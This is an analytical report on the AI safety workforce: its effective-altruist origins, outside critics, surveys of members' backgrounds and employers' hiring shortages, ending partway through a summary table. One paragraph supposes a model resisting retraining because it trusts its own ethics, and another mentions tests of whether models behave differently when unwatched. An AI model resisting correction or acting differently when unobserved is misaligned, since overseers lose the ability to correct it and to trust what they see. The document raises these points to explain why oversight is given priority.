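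Respondents were more positive about effective altruism's effect on the work itself. Fourteen people answered a question on whether engaging with the movement makes someone's AI safety work better or worse, and the average was 4.9 on what seems to be a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. Some credited the movement with good reasoning and sensible priorities. Others complained that it steered promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive problems, and that outsiders associated it with cults.

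Justen and colleagues warn that these opinions come from experts whom the centre's experienced staff already knew. People who thought the movement had damaged the field were less likely to be on the list and perhaps less likely to answer, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the mild praise. People this close to the movement who advise others to drop its name have probably seen the name put someone off.

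### The outside critics

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) take a sociological approach to the field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Their evidence comes from web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities recruit members and teach them what counts as a good argument, and that members then carry those standards into companies, universities and policy organisations.

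*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of this, including the danger that members of a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation will all make the same mistake. It proposes a code of practice under which researchers would publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check the group's claims. This seems sensible, but the same people would still be doing the work. If none of them has ever done a hazard analysis, publishing the data won't supply one, though it might help a safety engineer elsewhere notice that it is missing.

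Gebru and Torres made a harsher criticism in the same journal, grouping effective altruism and rationalism with several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things people can, descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition survive, and that talk of "safety" helps AGI's builders avoid accountability.

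One objection is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Whether an AI agent can escape its container, for example, doesn't depend on the intellectual history of the person who predicted it. Another objection is that the argument treats people who want to build AGI and people who fear it as one movement. The two groups did share readers and conferences, and MIRI initially favored accelerating AI development. But MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment, a position that is hard to describe as cover for the companies.

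Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history. An aircraft engineer would recognise the reasoning, since the list of hazards for an autopilot starts from a statement of what the autopilot is for, and a system meant to do anything has no such statement. Of these critics' points, this one bears most directly on the field's lack of experience in hazardous industries.

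The political complaint is that this community's influence over government gives a few donors a say in public policy that nobody voted for. Ahmed and colleagues observe that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the community for answers. Transformer gives METR, which tests the companies' models, as an example of how close the ties can be. METR hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another funder connected with the movement. It began as a project of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, says its sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but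 that the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

That is a fair criticism, and good faith doesn't fully answer it. A regulator in aviation or nuclear power would expect rules on disclosure and on who may judge whose work. But a government that wants to test frontier models should also expect these ties, because nearly everyone with experience of such testing comes from a few small organisations. Barring these people would remove the conflict of interest, but also most of the expertise. Officials with long institutional experience may be more useful writing the rules and supervising the testers than running the tests.

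### Who else would have done it?

The communities' best defence is that for a long time hardly anyone else wanted to take on AI safety. Sandberg notes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear academic field, and that FHI had none of these at the start. A single philanthropist, James Martin, provided its first funding. Transformer found that even in 2025, US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. Without Open Philanthropy's funding, some of the research would probably have happened later, and much of it perhaps not at all.

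80,000 Hours similarly argues that the field would have far fewer people without active recruitment, though it accepts that the rise of large language models caused some of the growth. It cites the Coefficient Giving survey, which is weak support because someone who names a student group as an influence might have joined the field a year later without it. But some individual accounts are hard to dismiss, such as Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

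The defence is incomplete, because the communities' habits may have kept some of the established professions away. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some senior academics to conclude that its users were very confident and knew very little. When he asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, a common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. A safety engineer who searched journals for the field could easily have missed it. Still, different habits probably wouldn't have brought in many engineers before 2020, when there was no dangerous AI product to inspect and there were few paid jobs.

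In the comments on the Coefficient Giving post, one reader asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, or a career in public health, should switch to AI. The reader had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Another replied that two public health doctors now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that experienced people can move into the field, though few such examples come to mind among its thousand or more members.

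### Late 2026

Funding is the part of the field that has moved furthest from its effective altruist and rationalist origins. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong analysis, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to pay for research. Investors seeking a return have put about $268 million of venture capital into safety start-ups. More organisations started in 2024 than in any previous year.

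The public argument about AI has also spread beyond the people who started it. Qureshi describes an opposition that includes labour unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions and environmentalists fighting data centres, and says that the safety community is divided over whether these groups will distract from the largest risks. Some of them, particularly the unions, have decades of institutional experience, but so far their members have mostly joined the debate rather than taken jobs in AI safety.

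The workforce changes more slowly because earlier recruits are still there. Assuming nobody left, between just over a third and about three fifths of the people McAleese counted in 2025 had joined by 2022, when the older routes were strongest. The range is wide because his two figures for 2022 differ widely. These earlier recruits have also had the most time to become managers, mentors and grantmakers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and AI ethics, who had spent an average of 4.4 years in this kind of research. It selected people for their research record, so it would have missed most of those who run organisations or secure their computers.

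Coefficient Giving's recruiters have started to look for older people. The March 2026 post lists six kinds of project that its author would like somebody to start, including retreats for promising university students and a San Francisco Bay Area programme on AI risk for mid-career professionals.

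## What did AI safety workers study and do before?

According to the available surveys, AI safety is a young field whose members mostly have technical training. Many joined straight from university or after a few years in a technology job. Nobody seems to have taken a census of previous occupations, so there is no reliable figure for how many used to be physicists, lawyers or plant engineers.

Newer surveys mostly cover topics other than education and previous work. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field answered questions about the chance of catastrophe, the likely date of AGI and how to allocate resources. Of 647 people who took part in nine fellowships, including MATS and the governance fellowship at GovAI, only 12% had done another AI safety fellowship first, according to one tally. It doesn't record what the rest did before.

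An older set of interviews covered eleven researchers, who weren't a random sample. All had studied a science or technical subject, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of a doctorate, and nearly all the others had finished one or were working on one. Before working on AI safety, John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist, Ondrej Bajgar worked on text understanding at IBM, and William Saunders was at Google for a year and a half. None of these jobs involved dangerous machinery.

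### The AE Studio survey of 2024

The best-known survey of alignment researchers dates from spring 2024, when AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, recruited about 125 people, nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The donations they list total $3,720, enough for 93 people, so perhaps not everyone qualified.

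Most respondents were under 30. About 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years, but 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. One reader suspected that these leaders were more junior than that suggests, because many of the organisations were small, informal or poorly funded.

Berg and colleagues report that 84% of the sample was male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one, figures that are consistent only if roughly 7% of respondents gave another answer or none. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Such a group may lack contacts among conservative legislators.

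More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. Asked what the field neglected, several wanted to work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and others mentioned neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field. Safety engineering isn't among the disciplines AE Studio picked out from these answers. Respondents apparently felt the lack of expertise in minds and societies more than the lack of expertise in industrial operations, though researchers who have never met a safety engineer may not think to ask for one.

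The survey also found that respondents misjudged what their colleagues value. They overestimated, by a factor of about two and a half, how often others would choose high intelligence as the single quality that makes someone most effective. They underestimated how much others value work ethic, collaboration and people skills. A long career elsewhere can demonstrate these qualities at least as well as a degree.

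The survey results don't describe the whole field, even in 2024. Civil servants who test models for a government and security engineers who have never read LessWrong were unlikely to see the invitation. The write-up also doesn't break down respondents' earlier jobs, so the survey is better evidence that they were young than of which careers they had left.

### Who becomes a MATS fellow?

MATS has published more about its participants than most fellowships have. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes 63 fellows chosen from 429 applicants. Almost half of the fellows were still students. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, or 46% of those eligible. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026, uses the fellowship's own data to describe applicants.

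| Group | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, winter 2023–24 (including degrees in progress) | 3% | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| Alumni who replied in 2024 (highest degree earned) | – | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Applicants, winter 2025–26 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| Applicants, summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% |

The last row adds up to only 75%, so the apparent sharp drop in doctorates is probably due to missing data. Over the four cohorts before summer 2026, the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%, although the analysis concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less credentialed.

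Degrees are limited evidence of work experience, but Rocket and colleagues also asked fellows what they would have done that winter without MATS. About 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, 24% would have done alignment research alone, and 13% would have taken classes. The first group, about 13 people, may have had some production engineering experience, although a job at a technology company can also consist of fitting models to advertising data. MATS said it wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers.

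Joining the field can also mean giving up engineering experience. One of the alumni who replied to MATS, a former machine-learning engineer, thought staying in the old job might have made them a better engineer. That job involved harder technical problems, while the work at MATS was faster and dealt less with the underlying systems.

For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants who wanted to run experiments on models 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It then multiplied the research part by 0.6 if the person's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. If two applicants scored 80 on everything, one with directly relevant experience would keep the 80, while one who had spent ten years studying metal fatigue would get 64 (0.5 × 0.6 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80). A mentor with ten weeks to finish a project has good reason to prefer the first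 applicant, but the rule makes it harder for people from other industries to get in.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd said that MATS fellows vary in age and formal credentials, but that applicants need some research to show. Some people get in without the usual technical background. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, an applicant with no machine-learning experience describes getting a place after eight of nine research groups said no. That applicant had little work experience of any kind, so the case is not evidence of an experienced engineer's chances.

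For autumn 2026, MATS invited technical researchers who had never worked in machine learning, and policy professionals from fields such as national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear policy. Many of the policy professionals would bring institutional experience, but recruiting from nuclear policy wouldn't necessarily add experience in hazardous industries, because an expert on nuclear treaties has usually never operated a reactor.

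According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, the share of women among applicants who stated their gender has risen since the AE Studio survey, from 24% for the winter 2024–25 cohort to 31% for summer 2026. Women made up 28% of the people who met the mentors' standard in 2026.

The people who run the MATS fellowship have more varied careers than the typical fellow. MATS lists one research manager who spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and another who spent twelve years at Google studying how people use products. Both now help researchers plan and finish projects, so a survey that reached only researchers would miss them.

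There seems to be no comparable breakdown for GovAI or Horizon, which places people with technical knowledge in US government offices. This is a serious gap because both programmes prepare people for policy work, where one would expect more lawyers and former officials.

### How much do AI professionals know about AI safety?

People who build AI and people who work on AI safety have often read different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it. It omits two machine-learning terms that nearly everyone knew.

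| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
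| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to model how uncertain quantities depend on one another) | 41% | 44% |

In Field's survey, about 37% of respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence. The abstract's figure of 21% who "had heard of" it counts only those who knew it well or fairly well.

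Safety researchers knew the safety terms better than academics and industry professionals, and the machine-learning terms slightly less well. But the safety group seems to have had only 7 or 8 people. The published percentages are consistent with 8 of the 86 people who stated their profession, and the group's average scores are consistent with 7. Most of the group came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey, so their weaker knowledge of Markov random fields might reflect these trainees more than safety researchers in general.

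The professions also disagreed about the danger. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Yet the industry group agreed least that safety work often wastes time, averaging 1.9. Perhaps they were thinking of the work of making products reliable, which engineers can value without expecting a catastrophe.

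Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the alignment literature, but his data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When he gave respondents a short passage on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed.

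His list of safety terms also doesn't include "hazard analysis" or "safety case", so a nuclear safety engineer could fail the AI safety half of the test and still know a lot about preventing accidents.

### What philosophers do

Philosophers helped to found the field, and some now work at AI companies. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, leads Anthropic's work on the character of its model Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and judgement the company wants the model to have. Askell was its main author, and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote significant parts of it.

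The work involves deciding what a model should do when two good aims conflict, and philosophers have a lot of practice with arguments of this kind. Suppose Claude becomes convinced that its developers are making a moral mistake by retraining it. If its own ethics came first, it might resist. But a model whose ethics had gone slightly wrong in training would be just as confident, and would resist just when people most needed to correct it. So the constitution generally prioritises not undermining human oversight over the model's wider ethical judgement.

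Writing down good values doesn't ensure that a model has them. In the terms Khlaaf uses for a self-driving car, the constitution mostly describes what the system should do, so someone still has to work out what harm could result when it does something else. The work also requires people who can train the model and test whether the constitution made any difference.

Philosophers also take large claims apart. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and gives each a probability:

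1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and have advanced capabilities (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%).
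5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these numbers gives about 5%. A reader who thinks the total is wrong can say which step is wrong, and halving any one of the numbers halves the total. A reliability engineer might use the same method to estimate the chance of an explosion, multiplying the chances of a leak, a spark and a failed alarm. But she would have records of how often valves leak, while Carlsmith had to rely on judgement. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

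### What other backgrounds contribute

Physicists are used to looking for simple laws in messy data. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he co-founded Anthropic. His first-author paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model gets larger, roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. Doubling N therefore cuts the error by about 5%, if data and computing power aren't the limit. Regularities like this help people anticipate more capable models, but they also gave companies a reason to build larger ones, so the contribution to safety is mixed.

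Mathematicians have worked on questions that no experiment could settle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet had time to prove. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The result is elegant, but it has had little visible effect on how companies train models.

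Computer scientists and machine-learning researchers turn ideas into testable methods. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems, which Anthropic's job advertisement lists as a project, and tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one trying to mislead, chose them. This result made the idea more credible, but recognising a digit is very different from judging whether a plan for a power grid is safe.

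People who have worked in government or politics know more about getting rules adopted and enforced. Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, was one of the chairs who drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), along with machine-learning researchers and governance specialists. The chapter sets out what companies should assess and whom they should notify after a serious incident, with a first report due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Former legislators can add to what researchers know about how models fail, because they know that a duty is easy to ignore if it has no deadline.

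A few people have come from industries that run dangerous equipment. Simon Mylius spent 13 years integrating safety-critical hydrogen and high-voltage systems for vehicles, he says in the Future of Life Institute's *Simon Mylius*. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Simon Mylius*, he then used a GovAI fellowship in 2025 to apply Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to frontier AI. In STPA, an analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and asks how each control action could cause harm, for example by coming too late or not at all. Mylius also built the AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reports of harm from AI so people can look for patterns.

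Others use their industry experience to write about AI risk or develop standards for it. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer applies refinery risk assessment to AI. A former spacecraft test engineer wrote *Reflections on safety*, which is on the OECD's AI policy site. The engineer spent fifteen years in the space industry and was at the launch console in 2014 when a rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station exploded. The same engineer now develops risk management standards for AI.

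### Twelve careers

The twelve people in the table below illustrate the range of careers but are not a representative sample. Four industrial safety specialists were included deliberately, so their share of the table can't be used to estimate their share of the field. Each post is dated because people change jobs often.

| Person | Earlier career | Work in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning | Co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI (2023–24), then led alignment research at Anthropic (from 2024) |
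| Anca Dragan | Robotics professor at Berkeley | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (from 2024) |
| Aleksander Madry | Computer science professor at MIT | First head of preparedness at OpenAI, responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (2023–24) |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor at Johns Hopkins | Responsible scaling officer at Anthropic, in charge of its main safety policy (from 2024) |
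| Geoffrey Irving | Simulation software for films, including at Pixar, then machine learning | Chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (from 2024) |
| Paul Christiano | Theoretical computer science | Head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) |
| Amanda Askell | Philosophy | Leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic (2026) |
| Marietje Schaake | Member of the European Parliament | Co-chaired drafting of the EU code's safety chapter (2024–25) |
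| Heidy Khlaaf | Assurance of safety-critical software, including for nuclear plants | Chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute (from 2024) |
| Simon Mylius | Safety-critical vehicle systems | Leads incident tracking at MIT FutureTech (2026) |
| Former ExxonMobil engineer | Reliability and risk assessment in refining and chemicals | Writes for MIRI (2025) |
| Former spacecraft test engineer | Building and testing spacecraft | Develops AI risk standards, according to *Reflections on safety* (2024) |

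The six people in the table who have led safety work at a company or held a senior technical post at a government institute came from computer science, robotics or physics. The industrial specialists work at nonprofits, at a university or on standards. The table covers only twelve hand-picked people, so it can't show that companies turn safety engineers away. To check whether this pattern holds, a larger count would need to record where people work as well as what they did before.

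Such a count would also require full work histories. Most lists would describe Irving as a machine-learning researcher and omit the years he spent writing software that film studios used in production.

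## Which skills do employers say they cannot find?

AI safety employers mostly say they can't find people who can manage others, run an organisation or work with a government. Frontier AI companies also advertise for large numbers of security and software engineers. None of the main hiring studies since 2024 reports a shortage of people from hazardous industries, and only a few job advertisements come close to asking for them.

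Calls for particular professions go back further. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted to test methods such as debate by having people play the AI's part, and machine-learning researchers seldom know how to run experiments on people. Two years later Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, which argued that good software engineers could contribute without a research background. These arguments came from people who knew a few teams well. Organisations that train newcomers have since started asking employers more systematically which skills they need.

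### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) draws on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS staff held early that year with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. The interviews lasted from half an hour to two hours. The paper leaves out governance organisations because there was too little data on them, and it describes three types of technical worker.

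Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, is the main example, and Neel Nanda is another. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, link experiments to theory and choose what to work on based on their own ideas about how advanced AI might go wrong. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers, but they are best at managing people and projects and explaining the work to others. Most of MATS's staff are Amplifiers.

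Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves differently when its input gives no sign that it is being watched. An Iterator builds a test on Monday and has run several versions by Friday. A Connector asks whether the team could learn anything from those versions about a much more capable model. An Amplifier notices that a colleague is running nearly the same test, arranges for the two to share computing time, and makes sure somebody writes up the results.

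Nearly every employer wanted Iterators. Safety teams at frontier companies had a backlog of experiments, and small organisations wanted people to pursue the founder's idea. Amplifiers became important as organisations approached about 20 staff, because the founders could no longer manage everyone themselves. Few employers wanted Connectors, since most small organisations already had one in charge, and one interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

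In the comments, one of the report's authors said that many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The same author estimated that hiring one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a missing manager can hold up several other hires. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that management was the most important post the team was trying to fill, and that it was hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had managed people, knew a research or engineering environment and was enthusiastic about the team's research.

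Operational experience matters differently for each type. According to yams and colleagues, Amplifiers mostly develop through ordinary professional work outside the field, so a shortage of Amplifiers is largely a shortage of people with institutional experience. Iterators have nearly always proved themselves elsewhere first, often as fast engineers, and some have production experience. Connectors learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, so a previous career helps them less.

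### People who can supervise and manage

By the end of 2025, employers were more worried about a lack of senior people. John Teichman of MATS Research did 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that autumn and winter. He found that the field had plenty of talented junior researchers but too few experienced ones to supervise them.

This shortage tends to sustain itself. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, even if there is money for more. An organisation without spare mentors can't take on somebody who needs training, so it looks for people who can already work alone. It also can't risk a bad hire, so it relies heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Junior researchers who aren't hired then find it harder to gain the experience they need to become senior. At some larger employers, though, Teichman found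 that the obstacle was internal limits on headcount, even where teams had room for more people.

Much of what these employers lack is research experience, which isn't one of the three kinds of operational experience. Someone who has managed a refinery for twenty years can run a team, but probably can't spot when a junior researcher's experiment with a language model measures the wrong thing. Still, part of a research manager's job is ordinary management. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, reports Ryan Kidd's view that research managers often don't need to be great researchers. They need some familiarity with the research, but project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well.

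The same article says that the field lacks executives and that someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 could make a big difference, even without much direct AI experience. Few people could have gained that experience inside the field, because so many of its organisations are tiny.

In the summer of 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran leading organisations. According to its *Survey results* (2025), they struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. But for policy jobs, one to three years of experience seemed to be plenty. The article tells readers that they don't need ten years of experience or a niche skill, so some of the "experienced" people employers want could be in their twenties.

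BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also puts more weight on independence than on age. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work with little supervision and who cared about AI risk. Candidates could show this through years in a profession or a few impressive projects. Since few people have worked on AI safety for five years, these employers accepted a strong record on similar work elsewhere.

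Job advertisements give mixed evidence about how much experience employers want. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people at the start of their careers, but the sample is small and the author is anonymous. On the much larger 80,000 Hours job board, most AI jobs in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience. However, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* warns that employers often want people with decades of experience but don't advertise those posts publicly.

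### Are generalists the tightest constraint?

The strongest claim about a shortage is that a lack of generalists limits the field's growth more than a lack of researchers does. Staff of Constellation and of Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university groups and runs training programmes, made this argument on 13 April 2026 in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates). By generalists they meant programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff, founders and similar roles. They thought the field had more good ideas than people to carry them out.

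They counted about 20 research fellowships that were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Seven other programmes would train about 300 people in total. These cover journalism, communications, founding organisations, policy placements in Washington and Brussels, and running university groups, so few of the 300 would learn to manage a programme or an office. They also estimated that the existing routes into field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) led to only five to ten hires a year.

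The fellowship numbers alone don't show that the field trains too few generalists. The same source estimates that the field has about ten researchers for each generalist, so training seven or eight researchers for each trainee of any other kind would slightly raise the generalists' share. Vacancies are more informative. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board. It found a "research" tag on 1,571 postings and an "operations" tag on 702, a ratio of just over two to one. Some of the older "operations" postings were for strategy jobs, and excluding a rough estimate of their number raises the ratio to nearly three to one. Even that ratio suggests that the training programmes lean further towards research than the vacancies do.

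Topaz and colleagues say that research postings often attract dozens of qualified people, while a non-research posting may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. Those requirements are general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and a meaningful knowledge of AI safety. The last requirement is disputed, since several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks.

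These numbers come from the authors' own experience and from anecdotes, mostly about nonprofits that they don't name. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders over six months. They used the same post to invite applications to the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists that they were launching. This gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage, though they may equally have started the programme because they had noticed the shortage. Kairos also runs SPAR, a large research training programme, so it had some reason to play up the need for researchers too.

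The claim doesn't cover all non-research work. According to the paper, organisations can usually fill finance, law and human resources posts with experienced professionals who know little about AI safety. The posts that are difficult to fill involve decisions such as which applicants a fellowship should accept or which new project to fund.

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field had published about hiring, reaches broadly the same conclusion. It identifies heads of operations and chiefs of staff as especially scarce, because employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission but tend to find people who are only one or the other. However, its evidence on senior operations staff is thin, consisting of unpublished data, anecdotes and five interviews. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Grantmakers do seem scarce.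 The review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving has struggled to hire more.

Funders have already acted on this argument. The first Generator cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, and two of them ran a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Later in the year, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for its next two years and said that MATS had decided to start a track for founders and field-builders. If these programmes work, the April figures will soon be out of date.

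### People who have worked in government

Teichman's interviewees also said that many candidates for governance jobs were technically strong but didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials turn a proposal into a rule. Some of this is in textbooks, but other parts, such as knowing when to raise an issue and how to work with people who disagree with you, take practice. MATS Research therefore recommends placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks rather than giving them policy projects to do alone.

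The 80,000 Hours survey and BlueDot's interviews both mention a shortage of institutional experience. But MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and Zurek found almost no public information about what policy organisations need. The most comprehensive post she could find on the subject was from 2023.

A grantmaker working on AI governance told Zurek that experience of political advocacy is less valuable than people think, because feedback in policy is slow and weak. Advocates seldom learn which of their actions worked, and they often disagree strongly with one another. Zurek points out that the grantmaker had entered the job early in their career. The argument is reasonable for judging whether a law would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because nobody gets quick feedback on that. It is less convincing for practical matters, such as which department should receive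 a draft, where an official usually learns of a mistake within days.

### Engineers who have run large systems

Teichman found two tracks for technical safety staff at frontier companies. Researchers try out new ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into systems that many people use. The engineers also have to keep a fix in one area from causing problems in another, since a change that stops a model from giving harmful answers might also make it worse at writing code or following instructions.

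Production work usually requires senior software skills that take years in industry to develop, and outsiders can't practise it because they have no access to the companies' systems. The companies therefore rely heavily on their existing engineers to fill these posts. A company could solve a serious shortage of such people on its safety team by moving staff from other teams, without anyone outside hearing about it.

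OpenAI's job advertisements show how broad the word "safety" has become. For the role of *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, OpenAI asks for at least five years of engineering at technology companies and skill in JavaScript, databases and React, a toolkit for building web pages. Direct experience of AI isn't necessary. The person would build tools for researchers and policy writers, which is useful work, but an aircraft maker wouldn't call it safety engineering.

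Zurek's count of job postings gives the best idea of how much demand there is. 80,000 Hours tags each job with the main skills it requires, and one job can have several tags:

| Skill | All 3,654 postings | 645 postings at AI companies | 349 leadership postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
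| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | – | 52% |

Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) required information security skills. 68% required information security, software engineering or both, compared with 26% of jobs elsewhere. Leadership jobs most often required management skills and rarely required technical ones.

Government demand for production experience is concentrated at the UK AI Security Institute, which posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs. A third of its jobs required software engineering, compared with 20 of the 171 elsewhere in the public sector. Tech Nation's listing for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* at the institute calls for deep experience of Amazon's cloud services and their security.

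However, job postings measure demand rather than scarcity. A company may advertise 50 security jobs and fill them all in a month, while a nonprofit may advertise once for a chief of staff and still be looking a year later. Other evidence suggests that security people are hard to find. Zurek's review cites a 2023 survey in which respondents often named them as particularly needed, and notes that few programmes train people for AI security.

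### The shortages sorted by kind

The table below compares the main sources and sorts what they report under the three kinds of operational experience:

| Source | Evidence | Who is scarce or in demand | Kind of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues | 31 interviews, early 2024 | Iterators | Mostly research skill, some production |
| | | Amplifiers | Institutional |
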